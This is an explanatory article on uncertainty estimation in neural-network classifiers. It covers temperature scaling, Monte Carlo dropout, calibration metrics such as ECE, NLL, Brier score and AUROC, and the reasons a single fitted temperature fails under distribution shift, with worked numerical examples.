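# Monte Carlo dropout and temperature scaling as uncertainty methods under increasing distribution shift

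## Confidence, calibration and discrimination when the data change

Temperature scaling and Monte Carlo dropout are two methods for getting trustworthy probabilities out of a neural-network classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as photographs into a fixed list of classes. A classifier gives each answer a confidence between 0 and 1, which people read as the chance that the answer is right, but this number is often too high. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared a small image classifier designed in 1998 with a 110-layer one. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The large network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

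The problem tends to grow under distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model receives in use and the data it was trained on. Accuracy usually falls when, for example, a hospital buys a new scanner or a camera lens gets dirty. Checking whether confidence falls with accuracy requires a different measurement from checking whether confidence still separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

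### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit. Logits can be negative and have no fixed scale, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a network classifies photographs as cat, dog or fox, and outputs the logits 2, 1 and 0 for one of them. The exponentials of the logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives the probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The prediction is "cat" and the confidence, the probability of the predicted class, is 0.67.

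Adding the same amount to all three logits doesn't change the confidence, because only the differences between them matter. Multiplying or dividing them does change it. Dividing logits of 4, 2 and 0 by 4 gives 1, 0.5 and 0, which lowers the confidence from 0.87 to 0.51, though the prediction is still "cat". A network can therefore rank the classes correctly and still be too confident or not confident enough.

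Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed to correct miscalibration, divides all the logits by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax. Engineers fit T on a calibration set of labelled examples kept out of training. The scaling does not change the predicted classes.

Monte Carlo dropout runs the same input through the network many times, switching off a different random selection of units on each run, and averages the predicted probabilities. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, justified this by arguing that training with dropout is approximate Bayesian inference, and that disagreement between the runs therefore reflects uncertainty about the model itself.

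Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model, and more data would reduce it. The rest, called aleatoric uncertainty, is irreducible. A smudged digit that could be a 1 or a 7, for example, stays ambiguous however many digits the network trains on. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) make the same distinction in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* A single confidence score does not distinguish the two, since 0.5 might come from an ambiguous picture or an unfamiliar one. Shift can add both kinds. An unfamiliar scanner mostly adds epistemic uncertainty, whereas heavy blur also destroys information that more training cannot recover.

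### Calibration and discrimination can come apart

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy. Of 100 predictions made at 0.8, about 80 should be right. In symbols, with Ŷ the predicted class, Y the true one and P̂ the confidence:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

Discrimination is how well confidence ranks correct predictions above incorrect ones. Most work on detecting a classifier's errors uses "discrimination" and "ranking" interchangeably, but Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, use "discrimination" only for decisions at a fixed threshold and call the ordering "ranking".

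Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) compare 523 image classifiers in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*. They open with an example showing that a model can be well calibrated without discriminating between its right and wrong predictions, and vice versa. Two models predict whether a stock will rise, fall or stay level. Model A is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong.

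Model A is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Model B discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated, since its 0.6 predictions are always right and its 0.4 predictions are always wrong. An investor who trades only when B's confidence is 0.6 never makes a bad trade. A's confidence can't be used to avoid bad trades, so each trade carries a 5% risk of being bad.

B's fault is also easier to fix. A few labelled examples would show that 0.6 should be mapped to 1 and 0.4 to 0, whereas remapping A's single value can't separate its good predictions from its bad ones. But the fix only works while the data stay the same. If the market changes and B starts making mistakes at 0.6, mapping 0.6 to 1 will be wrong too.

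A perfectly calibrated forecast can be less useful than a slightly miscalibrated one. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) compares two rain forecasts. The first always gives the base rate, the overall frequency of rain. The second almost always correctly predicts 0% or 100%, but is slightly miscalibrated on the rare occasions when it predicts close to 50%. Whatever the payoffs, a person acting on the second forecast does at least as well as with the first, and often better.

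### Expected calibration error, by hand

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

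Take a hundred predictions in three bins.

| Confidence | Predictions | Mean confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.94 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.070 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.11. The model is overconfident in the upper two bins and slightly underconfident in the lowest.

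The ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. Merging all three bins gives a mean confidence of 0.78 and an accuracy of 0.69, so the ECE is only 0.09, because underconfidence in the lowest bin cancels some of the overconfidence in the others. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) show that plots of forecast probability against observed frequency for 86 rainfall forecasts for Niamey, Niger, looked drastically different with 9, 10 and 11 bins. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins, and many later studies followed them, so their ECE values are at least comparable.

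A more serious weakness of ECE is that a constant prediction can get a perfect score. Replacing all hundred confidences in the table with 0.69 reduces the ECE to zero, but the confidences then give no information about which predictions to trust. Ovadia and colleagues make the same point about a classifier that returns the overall class frequencies for every input.

Other calibration measures have the same flaw. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, proved that under every measure known before theirs, replacing all predictions with their average never raises the error on any sample. In their example, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 has an ECE that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. A forecaster who reports the true probabilities has an ECE of at least 1/3 when it is computed without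 bins, because no two reports coincide and each is compared with a single outcome of 0 or 1. Their replacement measure uses two bins with a randomly placed boundary, and reporting the true probabilities minimises its expected value. A low ECE is therefore weak evidence for any method that pushes confidences towards a common value.

### Scores that mix calibration with accuracy and ranking

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) looks only at the probability the model gave to the true class:

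$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log p_i(y_i)$$

The negative log-likelihood of a prediction is 0.69 when the model gives the true class a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 when it gives it 0.01, and there is no upper limit. A few confident mistakes can therefore dominate the average, and Ovadia and colleagues list this emphasis on extreme probabilities as the measure's drawback.

The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, where the true class counts as 1 and the others as 0:

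$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_k (p_{i,k} - y_{i,k})^2$$

Some researchers, including Ovadia and colleagues, divide the Brier score by the number of classes, so scores from different studies may not be on the same scale.

Both are proper scoring rules, so on average no forecast scores better than the true probabilities. This prevents a model from gaming them with a constant prediction. However, each combines several qualities in a single number, and one has to decompose it to see which of them changed.

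For the Brier score this is easy to do. It is simplest with only two outcomes, the prediction being right or wrong, which is how *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) applies it. In a bin where confidence is p and accuracy is q, the average squared error is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Expanding and regrouping, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) does step by step, turns this into (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Averaging over bins with weights w, and writing a for overall accuracy, gives

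$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum w(p-q)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum w(q-a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability is the calibration error, so smaller is better despite the name. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between bins, and larger is better. The uncertainty term is the score a constant forecast at the overall average would get, so it serves as a benchmark. A forecast is useful if its resolution exceeds its reliability term, according to *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013). The Brier score decomposition is exact when forecasts take a limited set of values. Dimitriadis and colleagues warn that it fails for continuous forecasts, which neural networks usually produce, so published values of the three terms are approximations.

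The decomposition is exact for the stock-market models. Model A has reliability 0, resolution 0 and uncertainty 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, so its total score equals the uncertainty term. Model B has reliability 0.16, resolution 0.24 and uncertainty 0.24, for a total of 0.16. B has the highest possible resolution, but A's total is lower, and therefore better, because A is more accurate.

A rising Brier score on shifted data does not by itself show that calibration has worsened. If accuracy falls from 95% to 50%, the uncertainty term of the Brier score rises from 0.0475 to 0.25. The score of a model with no resolution would therefore become about five times worse even if the model stayed perfectly calibrated.

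### Ranking errors and declining to answer

The usual measure of discrimination is the failure AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Random or constant confidence gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The 69 correct and 31 incorrect predictions in the table above form 2,139 pairs, and if every prediction had its bin's mean confidence, the failure AUROC would be 0.64.

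Failure AUROC does not measure calibration or accuracy. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, show how this can mislead. A method that changes the predictions also changes which ones are errors, and if it adds mistakes that are easy to detect, its AUROC rises while the classifier gets worse. Averaging over dropout runs can change predicted classes in this way but temperature scaling cannot, so a comparison of the two methods on AUROC alone may be based on two different sets of errors.

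People often want to know how a system would perform if it answered only when its confidence was high enough and handed the remaining cases to a person. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Answering only the top bin of the table gives a coverage of 0.5 and a risk of 0.20. Adding the middle bin raises coverage to 0.8 and risk to 0.275, and answering everything raises them to 1 and 0.31. Plotting risk against coverage for every confidence threshold produces the risk-coverage curve. In a real example from *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained an image classifier that had an error rate of 7.08% on unshifted test images. When it answered only the 84.82% of images with the most concentrated softmax probabilities, the error rate fell to 2.05%.

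The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarizes the curve in one number, and lower is better. Model A's risk is 0.05 at every coverage, so its AURC is also 0.05. Model B's risk is zero up to a coverage of 0.4 and then climbs to 0.6, which gives an AURC of about 0.23 (Galil and colleagues report 0.12, which does not match the curve). A has the better AURC, but B has the lower risk at every coverage below about 0.42.

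Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC because it combines accuracy and ranking. Two years later, an overlapping team found that AURC gives too much weight to high-confidence errors (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024, *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*). They proposed dividing the number of errors among accepted inputs by the number of all inputs, including those the system declined. By this measure, the top bin of the table has a risk of 10 in 100, compared with a selective risk of 10 in 50.

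| Measure | Better when | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | lower | 0 | 0.40 |
| NLL | lower | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| Brier score, three classes | lower | 0.096 | 0.54 |
| Failure AUROC | higher | 0.5 | 1 |
| AURC | lower | 0.05 | 0.23 |

A's confidence is constant, so its column also shows how well a constant confidence can score. It reaches the best possible value only on ECE. Its NLL, Brier score and AURC are good because A is right 95% of the time. AUROC is the only measure in the table that favours B.

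### Three kinds of shift, and what an ideal method would do

Input corruption is the easiest kind of shift to study. The classes stay the same, and experimenters can add blur, noise or another distortion in steps of known strength and plot the results against severity.

Data from new sources are closer to what happens in deployment. Jaeger and colleagues mention medical images from other scanners and clinical sites, and satellite images from other seasons. The same classes still apply, but many things change at once, and the size of the shift can't be set directly. Jaeger and colleagues also include unfamiliar varieties of a known class in this category, such as animal breeds missing from the training set.

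The third case is an input from a class that was not in the training data, often called an out-of-distribution input. A classifier trained on apes and bears may receive an image of a meerkat, or of something as remote as a house number, and any class it predicts will be wrong.

For the two kinds of shift with known classes, Ovadia and colleagues would like predictions to become less certain as accuracy falls, so that a model calibrated on familiar data stays calibrated. Suppose increasing blur lowers accuracy from 92% to 75% and then to 50%. An ideal method's mean confidence would fall from 0.92 to 0.75 and then to 0.50. A method whose mean confidence fell only to 0.88 and then to 0.80 might start out perfectly calibrated, but its ECE would end up at least 0.30, because ECE cannot be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and overall accuracy.

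Matching average confidence to average accuracy is only the minimum, since a constant confidence of 0.50 on the most blurred images would also achieve it. An ideal method would sharply lower confidence on the images that the blur has made illegible and preserve it on those that are still legible. This requires discrimination, which ECE does not measure.

When inputs belong to classes the model was not trained on, accuracy is zero, but softmax confidence cannot fall below one divided by the number of classes. A ten-class model is therefore overconfident by at least 0.1 on every such input. For this reason, researchers test whether confidence is lower on these inputs than on familiar ones. They either compare the two confidence distributions directly, as Ovadia and colleagues do, or compute an AUROC for telling known classes from unknown ones. This AUROC differs from the failure AUROC because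 it rewards high confidence on any familiar input, including the ones the classifier gets wrong.

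## How temperature scaling works and why one temperature does not follow a shift

The formula for temperature scaling is the softmax with every logit divided by a positive temperature T:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At T = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. As T grows they all approach 1/K, where K is the number of classes, and as T approaches zero the confidence approaches 1. Temperature scaling also works without the logits, since dividing the logarithms of the probabilities by T and applying the softmax gives the same result, as Mattei and Loureiro show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026).

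### Fitting the temperature

1. Train the network and freeze its weights.
2. Run it on the calibration set and store the logits and the true labels.
3. Find the T that gives the lowest NLL on those examples.
4. Divide the logits of every later input by that T.

Suppose a two-class network classifies 100 calibration images and gets 90 right. For each image, the predicted class's logit exceeds the other class's by a margin of 4.39. At temperature T, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−margin/T)).

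| T | Confidence | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

The best temperature is 2, where confidence equals accuracy. At T = 1, each of the ten errors has a high loss of 4.4. At T = 4, the total loss on the errors is lower than at T = 2, but the total loss on the 90 correct predictions rises by more than that reduction.

The calibration examples have to be new to the network because a large network gets almost all of its training images right. It can then keep lowering its training loss just by making its logits bigger, which makes its predictions more confident. Guo and colleagues saw this effect on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the NLL on the same images got worse. A temperature fitted on the training images would miss this overconfidence because the network makes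 hardly any errors on them.

### Results on clean test data in 2017

Guo and colleagues tested temperature scaling on 19 combinations of network and dataset, covering images and text. It lowered the ECE in 18.

| Dataset | Network | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 110-layer ResNet | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| Bird photographs, 200 species | 50-layer ResNet | 9.19% | 1.85% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 152-layer ResNet | 5.48% | 1.86% |
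| 20 News articles | 3-layer text network | 8.02% | 4.11% |
| Reuters articles | 3-layer text network | 0.85% | 0.91% |

The Reuters network, which was already close to calibrated, was the exception. On CIFAR-100, the NLL of the 110-layer network fell from 1.50 to 1.04, and its error rate stayed at 27.83%.

More flexible corrections did no better than temperature scaling. Matrix scaling multiplies the logits by a table of weights, one for every pair of classes, and it raised the CIFAR-100 network's ECE to 25.49%. That table has 10,000 weights, and the calibration set had only 5,000 images. Vector scaling uses one factor per class, but the fitted factors were nearly equal, so it had almost the same effect as temperature scaling.

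In all of these tests, the calibration and test examples came from the same dataset, and Guo and colleagues state that they assume both follow the same distribution. The results are good evidence for temperature scaling on familiar data but provide no evidence about how it performs on shifted data.

### What the fit guarantees

Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of temperature scaling for calibration, but Mattei and Loureiro trace it to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the same one-parameter model to test whether two-outcome forecasts were calibrated. Theory about the method is still sparse, and Mattei and Loureiro collect and prove several of its basic properties.

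The NLL on the calibration set is a convex function of β = 1/T, so a search can't get stuck in a false minimum. It is convex because its curvature at any β is the variance of the logits under the model's probabilities, averaged over the calibration examples, and a variance can't be negative. If the model makes at least one error on the calibration set, there is a single best β. Almost any solver will find it, and Guo and colleagues needed about ten iterations, which took a fraction of a second.

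The slope of the loss shows what the fit achieves:

$$\frac{d\,\text{NLL}}{d\beta} = \frac{1}{\beta}\bigl(\text{observed loss} - \text{expected loss}\bigr)$$

The observed loss is the NLL on the true labels. The expected loss is what the average NLL would be if the labels were drawn at random from the model's own probabilities. In the example above, the expected loss at T = 1 is 0.07, while the observed loss is 0.45. At T = 2 both are 0.33, so the slope is zero and the search stops.

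This equality concerns an average over the whole calibration set, so it is a weaker condition than calibration. Suppose half the images have a margin of 4 and the network is right on 95% of them, while the other half have a margin of 2 and it is right on 55%. The best temperature, 2.14, gives confidences of 0.87 and 0.72, so the model is underconfident on the easy half and overconfident on the hard half, with an ECE of 0.13. One temperature can calibrate both halves only if the log-odds of being right, ln(accuracy/(1 − accuracy)), are proportional to the margin. Here the log-odds are 2.94 and 0.20, which differ by a factor of almost 15, while the margins differ by a factor of 2.

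This example needs higher confidence on some images and lower confidence on others, which temperature scaling can't provide. Mattei and Loureiro give a short proof, building on earlier work, that raising T increases the entropy of the predicted probabilities for every input. Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over the classes. Raising T also increases most other reasonable measures of spread and always lowers the confidence. The probabilities stay the same only for inputs whose logits are all tied.

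They also prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction that never changes a predicted label. A general linear correction turns the logits z into Wz + b, where W is a matrix and b a vector. If all the logits are zero, every class is tied, and the correction must preserve the tie, so the entries of b must all be equal. The off-diagonal entries within each column of W must also be equal, by the same reasoning applied to other tied logits. The corrected logits are therefore a positive multiple of the original logits plus an amount that is the same for every class, and adding that amount does not change the softmax output. A more flexible correction that keeps every label has to be nonlinear.

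### When the calibration set contains no errors

Fitting T fails if the model classifies every calibration example correctly. Lowering T raises the probability of the predicted class, which is always the true class, so the NLL keeps falling and the best temperature is zero. The scaled model then gives every prediction a confidence of 1.

In the two-class example, the best temperature is 2 with ten errors in 100, 0.96 with one error, and drops to zero with none. A calibration set can easily contain no errors by chance, since a classifier with a true error rate of 2% has a 13% chance of making none on 100 images. Mattei and Loureiro mention two remedies. The first forbids temperatures below 1, so that the fit can never raise confidence. The second smooths the labels slightly, which has much the same effect as adding a few imaginary errors.

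### Why the temperature does not carry over

Temperature scaling fits T to the relationship between margin size and error frequency in the calibration set, then holds T constant. A new input affects its own confidence only through its logits, so if a shift makes errors more common at a given margin, the method does not lower the confidence to match.

Suppose the two-class network from the first example, with its fitted temperature of 2, classifies blurred images. The blur lowers the margins from 4.39 to 2.77 and the accuracy from 0.9 to 0.6.

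| | Clean images | Blurred images |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 4.39 | 2.77 |
| Confidence at T = 1 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Confidence at T = 2 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| T that would match accuracy | 2 | 6.8 |

Confidence falls, but only a third as much as accuracy, so a model that was perfectly calibrated is now overconfident by 0.20. Its NLL on the blurred images is 0.78, worse than the 0.69 it would get by predicting 0.5 every time. Temperature scaling still helped, because without it the gap between confidence and accuracy would have been 0.34.

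A temperature of 6.8 would correct the confidence on blurred images, but it would lower the confidence on clean images to 0.66, where accuracy is 0.90. No single temperature therefore suits a mix of clean and blurred images. Temperatures this high can also squeeze confidences into a narrow range.

Confidence need not fall at all. Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, works out a simple case exactly. The setting is graph neural networks, which classify the points of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network, using information from their neighbours. Take two equally common classes, and write t for the logit of the first class relative to the second. In the first class t follows a normal distribution with mean m and variance s², and in the second one with mean −m and the same variance. By Bayes' rule, the true log-odds of the first class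 are then

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{class 1}\mid t)}{\Pr(\text{class 2}\mid t)} = \frac{(t+m)^2-(t-m)^2}{2s^2} = \frac{2m}{s^2}\,t = \kappa t$$

The softmax uses t itself as the log-odds, so the model is calibrated if κ = 1 and overconfident if κ < 1, and the correct temperature is 1/κ. With m = 2 and s² = 4, κ is 1, and accuracy and mean confidence are both 0.84. If noise in the inputs doubles the variance, accuracy drops to 0.76 and the correct temperature becomes 2. But mean confidence rises slightly, to 0.86, because the noise pushes many logits further from zero.

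Noise of this kind can only cause overconfidence, but a change in the graph can also cause underconfidence, as it does when the new graph links points of the same class more often than the old one. So it isn't safe to fit T and then raise it a little to allow for shift.

Bahi also tested how much one well-chosen temperature could achieve. On simulated graphs where a shift had cut accuracy to 0.61, the ECE was 0.203 without scaling and 0.191 with a temperature fitted before the shift. A temperature fitted to labelled examples from the shifted graph lowered it to 0.024. On five real graphs with added noise, temperatures fitted to labelled examples from the shifted data gave an ECE of 0.024 or less every time. Temperatures fitted before the shift lowered the ECE on four of these graphs but raised it from 0.145 to 0.206 on the fifth. A single temperature was enough in all these cases, but finding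 the right one required labels from the shifted data, which people who deploy a model often don't have.

Some shifts leave a network calibrated. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, prove exactly when this happens for shifts that change which inputs arrive but not the correct class probabilities for any given input. Among the inputs that receive a given confidence, the average true probability of being right must be the same before and after the shift. Suppose a network is right on 95% of easy images, with confidence 0.95, and on 60% of hard ones, with confidence 0.6. If the share of hard images rises from 10% to 50%, accuracy and mean confidence both fall from 0.915 to 0.775.

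Blur breaks this condition when the network gives blurred images a confidence of 0.8 but classifies only 60% of them correctly. With two classes, temperature scaling can't restore it, because inputs with equal confidence before scaling still have equal confidence afterwards. In an extreme example from Dong and colleagues, networks trained on handwritten digits had to read photographed house numbers, and temperature scaling lowered the ECE of a 20-layer network only from 68.2% to 68.1%. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) report that simulated cloud and other corruptions worsened the calibration of satellite image classifiers, and that temperature scaling could not counteract this.

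CLIP models seem to be an exception. They learn from captioned pictures and classify a new picture by comparing it with a written description of each class. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) reports that the best temperature for such a model was about the same across datasets and wordings of the descriptions. In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024), temperatures fitted on ordinary ImageNet pictures also lowered the calibration error on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because an earlier classifier got them wrong. The other models in that comparison did not improve in this way. Presumably the relationship between margins and errors varies less between datasets in CLIP models, but neither result explains why.

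### Temperatures below 1

The networks of 2017 were mostly overconfident, so their fitted temperatures were above 1. These temperatures lowered confidence, which still helped when shift made the overconfidence worse. Several newer image classifiers, including ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, are underconfident on familiar data (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025, *Beyond Overconfidence*). Fitting a temperature to an underconfident model usually gives a value below 1, which raises the confidence of every prediction, including the wrong ones.

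Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.90 on clean images but gives them a confidence of 0.80. The fitted temperature is 0.63, which raises the confidence to 0.90. On shifted images, the accuracy is 0.60 and the unscaled confidence is 0.70, so the model is overconfident by 0.10. Scaling raises that confidence to 0.79 and nearly doubles the gap, because it removes the underconfidence that had partly offset the effect of the shift.

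Hekler and colleagues observed both effects. On clean ImageNet images, temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016. On corrupted images, the unscaled ECE of the newer models fell as the corruption got stronger, because growing overconfidence cancelled their initial underconfidence. Temperature scaling then raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at the second-highest level of corruption and by 0.034 at the highest. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) likewise found that temperatures below 1 increased confidence on errors when chest X-ray models moved to another dataset.

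A temperature below 1 can still help under shift. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) tested ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks. Their fitted temperatures were below 1. On corrupted ImageNet pictures, scaling improved ensembles of more than three networks but made a single network worse. On ImageNet-A, it made every model tested worse. The results probably differ because a temperature below 1 raises confidence, which helps a model that is still underconfident after the shift but hurts one that has become overconfident.

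### Overlapping classes

A single temperature can fail even without distribution shift. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2023) studies classes that overlap, meaning that some inputs could belong to either of two classes. Its theorem covers networks that fit every training label with high confidence and whose logits change little close to a training example. For an input in an overlap, such a network confidently predicts whichever label the nearby training examples have, although the correct probability is 0.5 for each of the two classes.

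Raising T lowers this false confidence, but it spreads the freed probability over all the other classes. Suppose that only two of 100 classes are possible, each with probability 0.5, and that the 99 lower logits are equal. The best temperature gives the top class the correct probability of 0.5, but it gives the other possible class only 0.005 and spreads the rest over the 98 impossible classes. ECE would not reveal this error, because it is calculated only from the predicted class. Chidambaram and Ge therefore compare all the predicted probabilities with the true ones, using the average extra NLL relative to a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. In this example the extra NLL is 2.3, compared with 3.9 for giving all 100 classes equal probability.

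They prove that the extra loss is at least of the order of

$$\left(1-\alpha-\frac{1}{k}\right)\log k$$

where k is the number of classes and 1 − α is the share of a class that overlaps with another. The loss from uniform guessing also grows like log k, so with a fixed overlap and many classes temperature scaling is no better than guessing, up to a constant factor. More calibration data would not help, since the proof allows T to be fitted with full knowledge of the true probabilities. Changing the training can help. For a variant of Mixup, a technique that trains the network on blends of several examples and their labels, they prove that the extra loss stays below a constant however large the overlap is, provided that the overlapping groups of classes lie far enough apart.

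Their experiments are less convincing than the theorem. They trained networks on two overlapping clouds of points in 300 dimensions, and as the overlap grew, the ECE after temperature scaling rose from 0.04 to 0.47 and the NLL from 0.26 to 4.30. With two classes, a large enough temperature gives every input a confidence close to 0.5 and an NLL close to 0.69, so a properly fitted temperature should never score much worse than that on data like the calibration set. The search for T probably stopped too early, in which case these numbers exaggerate the failure. The theorem isn't affected, because it assumes the best possible temperature.

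## Why temperature scaling can squeeze confidences into a narrow range

Raising the temperature T lowers every confidence, but by different amounts. Whether the confidences move closer together or further apart depends on the size of T relative to the margins and on the number of classes.

### Two classes

The two-class formula used earlier comes from dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the larger exponential. With m for the margin, it is

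$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m/T}}$$

The margin can't be negative, so the confidence can't be lower than 0.5. Suppose a network's margins run from 2 to 8.

| T | Confidence at margin 2 | Confidence at margin 8 | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.9997 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.622 | 0.881 | 0.258 |
| 12 | 0.542 | 0.661 | 0.119 |
| 20 | 0.525 | 0.599 | 0.074 |
| 200 | 0.502 | 0.510 | 0.007 |

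At T = 1 the confidences are so close to 1 that a larger margin hardly changes them. Raising T to 4 lowers them to a steeper part of the curve, and their range more than doubles in width. The range is widest at a T of about 2.9, and it is narrower than without scaling only when T is above about 12. At high temperatures the confidence for a margin m is close to 1/2 + m/(4T), so doubling T roughly halves the distance between any two confidences.

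Confidence depends only on the ratio m/T. A network with margins from 40 to 160 and a temperature of 20 has confidences from 0.881 to 0.9997, the same range as the network in the first row. A large fitted temperature therefore doesn't by itself show that the confidences are bunched together.

### More than two classes

With K classes, write g for the amount by which the predicted class's logit exceeds another class's logit. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives the general formula, in which the sum runs over the K − 1 other classes:

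$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j} e^{-g_j/T}}$$

As T grows, every term in the sum approaches 1 and the confidence approaches its floor of 1/K.

With more classes, confidences also fall towards the floor at lower temperatures than with two, because the softmax denominator has more terms. Suppose nine classes share the same logit and the predicted class's logit is between 2 and 8 higher. The confidences run from 0.451 to 0.997 at T = 1, from 0.155 to 0.451 at T = 4, and from 0.109 to 0.142 at T = 20. A temperature of 4 therefore narrows the range in this example, although it widened the range with two classes.

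### When the fitted temperature is large

The fit gives a large temperature when the margins are large but the accuracy is close to chance. The simplest case has a single margin m, with all the lower logits equal. The best temperature then makes the confidence equal to the accuracy a. Solving for T, as *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) does for any target confidence, gives

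$$T = \frac{m}{\ln\frac{(K-1)\,a}{1-a}}$$

With two classes and a logit margin of 8, matching confidence to an accuracy of 0.9 requires a temperature of 3.6. An accuracy of 0.6 requires 20, and one of 0.51 requires 200. At an accuracy of 0.5, the log-odds are zero and no finite temperature is high enough.

Now suppose that half the calibration examples have a margin of 2 and half have a margin of 8, and that the network is right on 60% of each. The margins carry no information about which predictions are correct. The loss is lowest when the average confidence equals the average accuracy, with each example weighted by its margin:

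$$\frac{2}{1+e^{-2/T}} + \frac{8}{1+e^{-8/T}} = 2(0.6) + 8(0.6) = 6$$

The solution is T = 16.7.

| | T = 1 | T = 16.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence at margin 2 | 0.881 | 0.530 |
| Confidence at margin 8 | 0.9997 | 0.618 |
| Accuracy at either margin | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| ECE | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| NLL | 2.06 | 0.678 |
| Failure AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Scaling has removed most of the miscalibration. The confidences are now close together because the accuracies are equal, so the narrow range fairly reflects how little information the logits carry about correctness. But it is useless for deciding which predictions to trust. A constant confidence of 0.6 would do slightly better than the scaled model, with an ECE of zero and an NLL of 0.673.

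Margins that do carry information can produce the same temperature. If the network is right on 50% of the examples at margin 2 and 62.5% of those at margin 8, the right-hand side of the equation is still 6, so T is still 16.7, but the failure AUROC is now 0.56. Discrimination can't be inferred from the fitted temperature, so it has to be measured separately.

With more classes, uninformative logits need not produce a narrow range. In the same example with ten classes and the nine lower logits equal, the best temperature is only 2.6, and the scaled confidences are 0.19 and 0.70. The accuracy of 60% is far above the minimum possible confidence of 0.1, so a temperature high enough to bring the two confidences together would make both far too low. The ECE falls only from 0.27 to 0.25. Squeezing is therefore mainly a risk when accuracy is near 1/K, which is much more likely with two classes than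 with a thousand.

### A medical model with a temperature of 200

The clearest real case comes from a model that states its confidence as text. In *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction*, Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues (2026) asked MedGemma, a medical model that reads images and answers in text, to sort 10,004 images of colorectal tissue into nine classes and give each answer a confidence from 0 to 100. MedGemma was right on 40.6% of the images, but it gave 96% of them the same confidence, and its lowest confidence on the calibration set was 90. The failure AUROC was 0.499, which is about chance level.

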